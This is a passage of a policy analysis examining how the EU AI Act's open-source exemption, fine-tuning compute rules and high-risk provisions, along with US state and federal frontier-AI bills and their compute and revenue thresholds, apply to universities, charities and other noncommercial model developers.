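Supporters of the exemption argue that open models receive more scrutiny because outside researchers can look for bias or security flaws without the developer's permission and have no commercial reason to hide what they find. This is a good argument for Olmo, whose training data anyone can search for the source of a fault, but a weaker one for models with secret training data. The exemption treats both alike. Finding a flaw also does not fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

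Shared knowledge is a better reason for the exemption. A developer who gives a model away receives only a small part of the benefit, so even a modest compliance cost may deter it from publishing. Under Calabresi's standard, the lost research is a cost of the duty. Critics can reply that the benefits also reach companies, as well as people who misuse models, and that the exemption deprives companies that build on an open model of information they need. Documentation for these companies would normally describe where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. If 200 companies each have to investigate this, the exemption may save the developer less than it costs everyone else. A fully documented model doesn't cause this loss, because the information is already public.

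Open-source organisations, including Hugging Face and EleutherAI, told EU legislators in 2023 that small developers could not bear duties designed for large companies. This argument is reasonable for volunteer groups, but the exemption does not depend on size. DeepSeek can claim it, while a small university laboratory with a research-only licence cannot. Legislators who want to help small developers could set lighter duties for them directly, as EU cybersecurity law already does for organisations that maintain open-source software.

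The main argument against the exemption is that developers cannot recall published weights, and most people who fine-tune them will have no duties as model providers themselves. This is a serious reason to require checks before release, but it does little to justify abolishing the exemption, which mostly removes documentation duties. If the EU repealed Article 53(2), a developer with a model just below the systemic-risk threshold would have to write down its test results, but it still would not have to test for dangerous capabilities. The exemption does reduce safety somewhat, because the AI Office might notice a worrying model sooner if it could ask for that documentation. But a better test of which models pose systemic risk would make open models safer than repeal would.

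Another objection is that rich companies can claim the exemption, which legislators justified partly by its benefits for research, even though documentation would cost them very little compared with training. The reply is that the public gets the same benefit from an open model whoever publishes it, and that universities often build on companies' models because they cannot afford to train their own. This reply is persuasive if the company has published enough for others to study the model properly, but much less so if it has published only the weights and a short guide.

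The EU could deal with most of these problems by basing the exemption more on what a developer publishes and less on its licence. Any developer that published the required documentation would then not need to prepare it again for the authorities. Ai2 would qualify without extra work, and so would a university that documented its model fully but restricted it to research. A company that kept its data and test results secret would have to report them to the AI Office, even if it gave the weights away.

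## People and groups who modify models others have built

Few noncommercial developers can afford to pretrain a large model, so most download one that someone else has published and modify it. Under the AI Act, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change is very large, which the Commission judges mainly by how much compute the change used. Under the separate rule for high-risk systems, giving a system a new purpose can be enough to make someone its provider, even without any training.

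### The one-third rule

According to the Act's preamble, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when that happens. In its 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land reproduces, the Commission considers a modifier the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission does not appear to have revised this test, and in July 2026 Mayer Brown reported no change to it.

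Modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold for someone modifying that model is a third of this, or about 2.4 × 10^23. A community developer who fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens uses about 4.8 × 10^19 operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. The costs below assume about $2.5 million per 10^24 operations, roughly what Ai2 reported for Olmo 3.

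| | Tokens | Operations | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | $1.8 million |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | $600,000 |
| Threshold if the original compute is unknown | 690 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | $83,000 |
| Community fine-tuning | 1 billion | 4.8 × 10^19 | $120 |

Nearly all community developers therefore do not have a provider's duties. To cross the threshold, a group would have to train on almost as much text as Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3. Yet *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a small modification can change a model's safety behaviour.

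The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute. A fixed threshold would cover people who modify large models but not those who make the same change to small ones. A relative threshold is a fair measure of how much training someone has done, but it is highest for the most capable models. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the one-third threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the compute used to train Apertus.

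The Commission could in principle act on a small but dangerous change, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question includes systemic risk. But it has given little sign that it will. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and names the one-third test as the way to identify such cases.

The test also leaves a gap for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a public laboratory takes another developer's model, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The modified model's total exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations, but the laboratory added only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative test. The original model remains below the threshold. Unless the Commission departed from its test, nobody would owe the systemic-risk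 duties for the modified model.

#### Duties above and below the threshold

A modifier who crosses the threshold becomes a provider only if they also place the model on the market, so the dispute over "commercial activity" affects modifiers too. The new provider's duties are fairly light, since it documents only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the full risk assessment.

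Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible for modifications below the threshold, even those it did not make. This is workable when the provider runs the fine-tuning service and can see what its customers do. The provider may even count as the modifier in that case, because the Commission looks at who controls the weights. Holding the provider responsible makes little sense for published weights, which strangers can alter without telling anyone.

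Orrick also sees an exception for a modifier who markets the changed model under their own name. If that covered every renamed upload, most community developers would become providers and the one-third rule would rarely matter. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended such a broad exception.

A more basic uncertainty is what counts as a model. Many hobbyists publish only a small file of adjustments that users apply to someone else's weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines never clearly define "model", which makes it unclear whether the Act regulates some modified models.

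A group can become a model's provider without changing the model if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution. The Commission then treats whoever builds the model into a system and supplies that system in the EU as the model's provider. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU in this way. A charity that overlooked such a clause and supplied a system in the EU would be breaking the licence, and might also have to document training it knows nothing about.

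### Tests based on capability or risk

Regulators could instead look at how a model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to do this. One is to test the original and modified models and compare their abilities or their answers to individual questions. The other is to rely on proxies, such as the amount of data or compute used, after experiments have shown which proxies predict a change in behaviour. The one-third rule is also a proxy, but the Commission bases the fraction on what it expects such a large modification to do, rather than on experiments.

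Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so any cut-off would be a policy choice.

A large change in behaviour is also not necessarily harmful. A university might train a model to answer only in Basque, or retrain one to remove information about pathogens. Both versions would differ greatly from the originals, and the second would be safer, but a test based only on behaviour would put new duties on both projects.

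A risk test would avoid this because it would depend on whether the modified model has weaker safeguards than the original or can do dangerous things the original could not. But developers would have to test a model to find out whether the law applies to them. For someone who has spent $120 on fine-tuning, a serious evaluation of dangerous capabilities could cost many times more than the project itself. Williams and colleagues add that modifiers may know too little about the underlying model to judge the risk properly.

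Williams and colleagues compare three policies. Legislators could regulate some modifiers directly, require the original developers to guard against risky modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary. They would reserve direct rules for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

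This order of priority fits Calabresi's standard, but the original developer cannot foresee everything. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to put reliable bounds in advance on how fine-tuning will change a model. For a model with published weights, the original developer's duty also consists largely of deciding whether to release it. If that duty made companies too cautious about releasing models, universities and volunteers would lose the models they build on.

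Compute has the great advantage that a developer can calculate it in a minute. But CERRE (2025), a European think tank with corporate members, warns that it may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. The present rule is a defensible way to spare harmless projects from paperwork, but it does not separate harmless modifications from dangerous ones.

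### New purposes and high-risk systems

Article 25 of the Act sets a separate rule for high-risk systems that does not depend on compute. Someone becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on one that is already on the market or substantially modify it. They also become the provider if they change another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, but under the Blue Guide, the new provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unchanged.

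CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, with new kinds of data and a feature that analyses video. This is probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether retraining the system on the latest year of applications, or lowering the score needed to make the shortlist, would count as one.

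For universities and charities, a change of purpose is the more likely route. A university that makes a licensed chatbot rank applicants takes this route even if it writes only a page of instructions. This result is sensible because the university chose the purpose and can check the rankings against its own records.

CERRE raises the harder case of teaching staff who use a chatbot to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand. Grading is a high-risk use, but the chatbot contributes to it only indirectly. If that were enough, many ordinary users would become providers. Article 25 also does not fit well if an AI agent starts doing high-risk work without anyone having chosen that purpose.

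Article 25 and the one-third rule can classify the same organisation in opposite ways. A volunteer group could spend months altering a language model and have no provider duties, while a school that pastes instructions into a finished product takes on all the duties of a high-risk provider. This difference is reasonable where the danger comes from how people use a system, as with admissions, but less reasonable for a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because that danger does not depend on a use listed in Annex III.

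### Missing documents

A new provider needs information that only earlier developers have, so the 2026 amendments set out what the original provider must supply. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reproduces the text that Parliament approved, which lists technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A university that publishes a small tool could do this with one sentence in the instructions.

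Suppliers have no such opt-out from the written agreements that Article 25(4) requires, even if they supply an open-source general-purpose model. This is hard to reconcile with the open-source exemption in Article 53(2), under which Ai2, if it is a provider, need not write documentation for everyone who builds on Olmo. Yet if a charity uses Olmo in a system that grades exams, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the charity and Ai2. The charity may have downloaded the model without ever contacting Ai2, and Ai2 could not negotiate with every such user even if it knew who they were.

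Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes the same problem when a builder gets a model through a cloud company and so has no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may withhold useful models from fields such as medicine if they think the duty to share information is uncertain or excessive. The AI Office may recommend voluntary standard terms, and a developer could publish these alongside its weights. It is unclear whether downloading a model on those terms would count as a written agreement.

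DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to cover testing, failure modes and model updates in their contracts. This is good advice for a company that buys access to a model, but a charity that downloads free weights has nobody to negotiate a contract with. Unless the model is as well documented as Olmo, the charity would have to run its own tests.

The gap widens when a hobbyist modifies a model before someone else builds on it. Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes an open model on medical text and a hospital builds a diagnostic system on the result. The volunteer is far below the one-third threshold, so the rules for general-purpose models do not require the volunteer to describe the added data. Even if the original developer had documented its model perfectly, the hospital would not know what had changed. Article 25(4) may require the volunteer to help the hospital, but only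 if the fine-tuned version is still a general-purpose model or its licence is not open source.

This is a weak point in the one-third rule, because the duty it removes takes so little work. A short note that names the original model, describes the added data and reports any safety tests might take an afternoon to write. Legislators could require such a note from anyone who publishes a modified model for others to build on, without imposing a provider's other duties.

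### Platforms that host models

Most community developers publish on a platform such as Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model is the developer who uploads it, not the platform. Hugging Face can still be the provider of models it develops itself.

Under the AI Act, a distributor makes another organisation's AI system available in the EU and must check certain paperwork if the system is high-risk. The definition covers systems, whereas most uploads to Hugging Face are models alone. Hugging Face also hosts web demonstrations, which can be systems, so it might be a distributor if one of those were high-risk. The Act gives it hardly any role for the rest of what it hosts. CERRE calls model platforms influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates", although they could be pivotal for monitoring risk.

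The EU's Digital Services Act fills part of the gap. A company that stores users' content is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it removes the material promptly once it learns of it. The company must give people a way to report such material, but authorities cannot make it monitor everything it stores. A system built to produce intimate images of people without their consent would probably count as illegal, since the AI Act now bans such systems. A model that has only lost some of its safeguards usually would not, so a platform that takes it down does so under its own rules.

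In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. It was an EleutherAI model that he had fine-tuned on posts from a message board known for racism. Hugging Face disabled access within days, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. A platform can also put a warning on a model's page or require users to request access. But anyone who already has a copy can upload it elsewhere.

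A platform can therefore act on a credible warning much more easily than it can test every upload. It could also do more to trace models. Hugging Face already lets developers name the model they started from. If it required this, the AI Office could look up which models were listed as built from one that turned out to be dangerous, though a developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could enter a false name.

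## Compute and revenue thresholds in US state laws and federal bills

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law for the most advanced AI models. Under all three, a developer's duties depend on how much compute it used to train a model and on its revenue the year before. A charity or university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have a few duties, but it would face the heavier ones, and the fines, only if its annual revenue exceeded $500 million. No noncommercial developer appears to have trained such a model yet. The compute threshold is about 15 times what Apertus used.

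### From computing costs to revenue

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 with no revenue test. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing would cost over $100 million at average market prices. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics said the bill would harm academic research, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

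Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traces the new bill's emphasis on transparency and reporting to an expert report on frontier AI policy. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, also used a compute cost threshold. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a different test, and lawmakers agreed to replace the cost thresholds with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York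 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

This change would greatly reduce the duties of a charity with a donated supercomputer. The first version of the RAISE Act valued compute at market prices, so it would probably have counted the donated compute. The charity could have argued that it had not "spent" anything. If the compute was counted, the charity would then have had to keep a safety protocol and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Under the amended law, the charity only has to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about its risks.

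### The definitions

Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Its definitions closely follow those of California and New York, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. None of the three enacted laws defines "developer" on its own. The terms they do define are:

- **Foundation model:** a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
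- **Frontier model:** a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.
- **Frontier developer:** a "person" who has trained a frontier model, or started to train one.
- **Large frontier developer:** a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
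- **Affiliate:** a person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or indirectly.

SB 53 (in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)) and the amended RAISE Act (printed by the New York State Senate (2026)) also count a developer as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. A hobbyist who fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is therefore not a frontier developer. Illinois's wording is shorter and slightly less clear on this point, but reading it to treat a $120 fine-tuning run as frontier development would be strange. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the definition also excludes people who only host or use other developers' models.

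These laws avoid two of the main uncertainties in the EU's AI Act. First, they have no "commercial activity" condition. They define "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so a university that publishes weights free of charge plainly deploys the model. Second, they have no general exemption for work before release, since they cover a developer once it starts training. All three laws do exclude from "deploying" the sharing of a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it, and Illinois adds "researching" to these purposes. A laboratory in Illinois can therefore let academics study an unreleased frontier model without publishing the report that a release would require.

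### Duties at each level

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report includes the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions. A volunteer group could write it in an afternoon, since it does not have to include safety tests and can be part of the model's ordinary documentation.

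Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or evades human control.

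Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a charity found that someone had stolen an unreleased model that could help design a pathogen, it would not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt, when the warning would be of little use.

Only large frontier developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must write, publish and follow a framework for this, review it every year, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The laws differ mainly in the details below.

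| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection (all frontier developers) | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and share of the regulator's costs (large only) | No | Yes | Yes |
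| Yearly independent audit (large only) | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation (large only) | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| College exemption | None | Academic research at New York colleges; Empire AI | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the New York and Illinois laws start on the same date. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

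A smaller frontier developer that ignored its duties would break the law without risking any of these fines. In California, an employee whose job covers critical safety risks could still sue the developer for retaliating against them for warning about catastrophic danger. A reputable university would probably comply anyway, but an organisation that didn't care about its reputation would have little reason to.

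### New York's exemption for academic research

The first version of the RAISE Act did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. This exempted their research from the whole law, because only large developers had duties under it.

The amendments kept the exemption in a different form. Section 1426 now provides that nothing in the law applies to accredited colleges and universities "in New York state", to the extent that they are engaged in academic research regarding AI models. The amended law also has duties for smaller frontier developers, so legislators needed broader wording to keep the exemption complete. But they also limited it to colleges and universities in the state. If MIT, in Massachusetts, published a frontier model that people ran in New York, it could have all the duties of a large frontier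 developer, while Columbia would have none for the same research, even though the two models would pose the same risk.

This exemption is much wider than the EU's in one respect, because nothing in it suggests that publishing a model ends the exemption. A New York university could train a model as capable as any company's, call the work research and publish the weights without assessing the risks. The university would lose the exemption if it sold access to the model, since a sale is hard to describe as academic research. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a chemistry department that trains a frontier model purely as a tool, because the research might not be "regarding" AI models.

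A second exemption covers Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes that shares a supercomputer in Buffalo. This exemption is not limited to academic research. Members that train models there in their own names might still have to rely on the college exemption, which a research institute that is not a college could not use.

Legislators also dropped a useful rule about model transfers. Under the first version, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient became the large developer. A company that bought a model outright from a college would have taken on duties that the college never had. The amended definition covers only whoever trained the model or started its training, so a buyer that leaves the model unchanged may have no duties under the law. If the college was exempt, nobody would have had to assess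 the model before the company sold it to the public.

California has no broad exemption for universities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois's Act has none either.

The cost of compliance is a weak justification for New York's exemption. Ai2's figures for Olmo 3 imply that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost roughly $250 million. A university that can obtain that much computing can afford to write a short transparency report. The full duties of a large frontier developer would cost much more, but they include the risk assessment that the university is best placed to do. An exemption from only audits and administrative fees would have saved universities money while still requiring them to do that assessment.

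### Public universities and government laboratories

A public university may be outside these laws even where there is no college exemption. In New York and Illinois, a "person" can be an individual, a corporation, an association or one of several other private bodies, "or any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would therefore cover the University of Chicago, which is private, but probably not the University of Illinois. A lawyer could argue that the University of Illinois is covered because it is legally a corporation, but that argument is weaker because "other" implies that the list includes only nongovernmental corporations.

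The definition does not distinguish between American and foreign governments, so the Swiss federal universities behind Apertus would probably be outside both states' laws even if their next model exceeded the threshold.

SB 53 does not define "person", so it is uncertain whether the law covers the University of California. California courts are often reluctant to read a general word like this to include public bodies when doing so would interfere with those bodies' governmental powers. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under California's law on false claims for public money, although the charter schools in the case were. The state constitution also gives the university considerable independence from the legislature, though general laws that protect public safety can still apply to it.

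SB 53 also includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that is meant to be part of the University of California if possible. Legislators wanted to give researchers more computing power, but did not specify whether a public university that used CalCompute to train a frontier model would have any duties.

Laboratories that government agencies run directly are probably outside the New York and Illinois laws for the same reason as state universities. But private contractors or universities run nearly all of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, and a contractor is usually a company, so it counts as a "person". SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and all three laws exclude risks from lawful federal activity. A contractor that trained a model for a federal laboratory might therefore have few duties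 in practice.

A state can give its own university instructions without fining it, which is a reason to treat public bodies differently. But unless the state uses that power to require model tests, the public may be less well protected from a state university's model than from a private university's.

### Four hypothetical developers

A charity with no sales that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations on donated computers is a frontier developer in all three states, but probably not a large one. Whether it counts as large is uncertain because none of the laws defines "gross revenues", and American accounting standards treat donations to a charity, including many gifts in kind, as revenue. If donations count, receiving $600 million in a year would make the charity a large frontier developer, but a gift of computing worth $250 million would not be enough on its own.

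A laboratory with wealthy investors but nothing to sell could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework, because investors' money is not revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Even if interest counts as revenue, $3 billion at 4% would earn $120 million a year, still far below the threshold. The laws would not require such a laboratory to carry out a full risk assessment, although it could pay for one more easily than many developers could.

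The third case is a consortium of five universities that trains a model on a public supercomputer. The consortium might be exempt in New York. In Illinois, its private universities are persons, and the consortium may be one too, because the definition includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If the consortium is the developer, its own revenue may be close to zero. The universities' revenue counts only if they are affiliates, which requires control, and none of the five equal partners controls the consortium.

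A private university like Stanford, with revenue in the billions, would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model alone, because the laws count all its revenue, including tuition and hospital fees. It could avoid this classification by forming a consortium with four others to train the same model, even though the five would have more money between them.

The affiliate rule works better in the fourth case, a nonprofit that controls a company. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, appoints the directors of the company that sells ChatGPT. If a nonprofit like this trained a frontier model itself, it would have to count the company's revenue as well as its own, so the company couldn't avoid the heavier duties by moving its training to the nonprofit.

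A company could still pay for training at a charity that it did not control. The charity would be the developer, and only its own revenue would count. The state might argue that a company that commissions a model has "initiated" its training, which would make the company a frontier developer as well. That argument would be fairly strong if the company had ordered a particular model, but weak if it had made a general grant and later used the result.

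### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees approved eleven over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, used a compute threshold without a revenue test, so a charity whose model met the threshold would have had the same duties as the largest company. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have had to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, data and weights on request. They could not have released a covered model, even as open source, without complying.

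In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have counted a developer as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue was above $50 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A charity with no revenue would have had no duties under the draft. The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which might have removed the charity's few duties under state law.

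#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, again covers developers without revenue. Its three tiers all apply to developers that train models above 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Gross revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report critical safety incidents |
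| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The large tier's revenue threshold is much lower than the states'. $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, one thirtieth of California's figure. But a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, unless interest on its savings counted as revenue.

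If meeting either condition were enough, the bill would cover this laboratory as a large developer. It might still not cover the charity with a donated supercomputer, because it counts only amounts "paid or incurred". A test based on the market value of the computing, like the one New York abandoned, would cover both.

The bill applies to an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and its definitions make no exception for colleges or nonprofits. The commerce requirement would probably exclude few of them. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that a nonprofit summer camp took part in interstate commerce because it served campers from other states. If people across the country download a charity's model, the charity would probably meet the requirement too. The bill also does not require an entity to be nongovernmental, so a state university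 is more likely to be covered than under New York's or Illinois's law.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines "affiliate" only in terms of control through an intermediary, while the state laws cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the Act would not require a nonprofit that directly owned a company to count the company's revenue. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it would matter a great deal to nonprofit developers that own companies directly.

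The bill is stricter about incidents than the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, points out that unauthorised access to weights and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody is harmed. A charity in the bottom tier would therefore have to report the theft of a dangerous model immediately, while the warning could still help. The same analysis describes a public register of developers in the upper two tiers. The *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day.

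#### More recent bills

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. It compares the bills' powers rather than the size of developer each would cover, but the powers would affect noncommercial developers in different ways.

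Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. For a charity that publishes weights, that is the right time to check the model, but a small organisation may struggle to pay for the independent assessment that approval would depend on.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. This would suit a university or volunteer group that could train a model but had no staff to test it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability is less useful against a charity with few assets, which could not pay for a major accident even if a court found it liable.

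The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, focuses on the AI system itself. A November 2026 article in *Reason*, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...", describes a ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development. A revenue threshold would make little sense in such a ban, because a system too dangerous for a company to build would be just as dangerous if a charity built it.

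In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If Hashim is right, the problem would be worst for open-weight models, because a court order issued after release could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

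### The case for revenue thresholds

The main argument for a revenue threshold is that some developers cannot afford to meet the full duties. Audits, security staff and risk assessments cost about as much for a small organisation as for a large one. If they cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but half the budget of a charity that has $10 million.

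The compute threshold already excludes almost every poor developer, so the argument is weaker than it would be if the laws covered ordinary models. Anyone who spends $250 million to train a model can spend another $5 million to check whether it is dangerous. A charity with donated computing and little cash is the exception, but a donor who provides $250 million worth of computing could reasonably add 2% for testing.

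Supporters also say that revenue thresholds protect newcomers. Fixed compliance costs give established companies an advantage, and the legislature's findings in SB 53 mention the need to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". This argument is reasonable for those companies but less persuasive for a newcomer that has just trained one of the world's most capable models, because it poses as much risk as its established rivals and may have billions of dollars from investors.

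Revenue is also easy to check, since most large organisations have audited accounts, and it gives a rough idea of how many people use a company's models. But it is almost useless for estimating use when a developer gives its models away, because a free model can have millions of users and earn nothing.

The basic objection to revenue thresholds is that revenue does not measure danger, since a charity's model can be as dangerous as a company's. A law could reasonably excuse the charity from registration fees, and perhaps from yearly audits, but not from testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

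Revenue figures can also be out of date. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. It could release several frontier models in 2027 without publishing a framework for any of them.

California may reconsider the figure, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. The changes are meant to ensure that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. Computing power, donations and investment are all resources, so the department could recommend counting them without departing from the law's purpose.

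### Training compute as a measure of danger

Compute is a better guide to risk than revenue, and developers can estimate it before training, which gives small organisations time to plan. But the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.

In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. Kaplan still thought compute was perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

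The compute threshold is a serious problem for the state laws, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the laws would require its safety framework to cover only models above the threshold, though it could voluntarily apply the framework to others. California's whistleblower protections are broader than its other duties because they refer to foundation models in general, so an employee could safely warn about a dangerous model below the threshold.

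A charity that trained only one model, with the same capability and training compute as those Claude models, would have no duties under these laws. Lowering the revenue threshold would not change this, because the charity would still not be a frontier developer.

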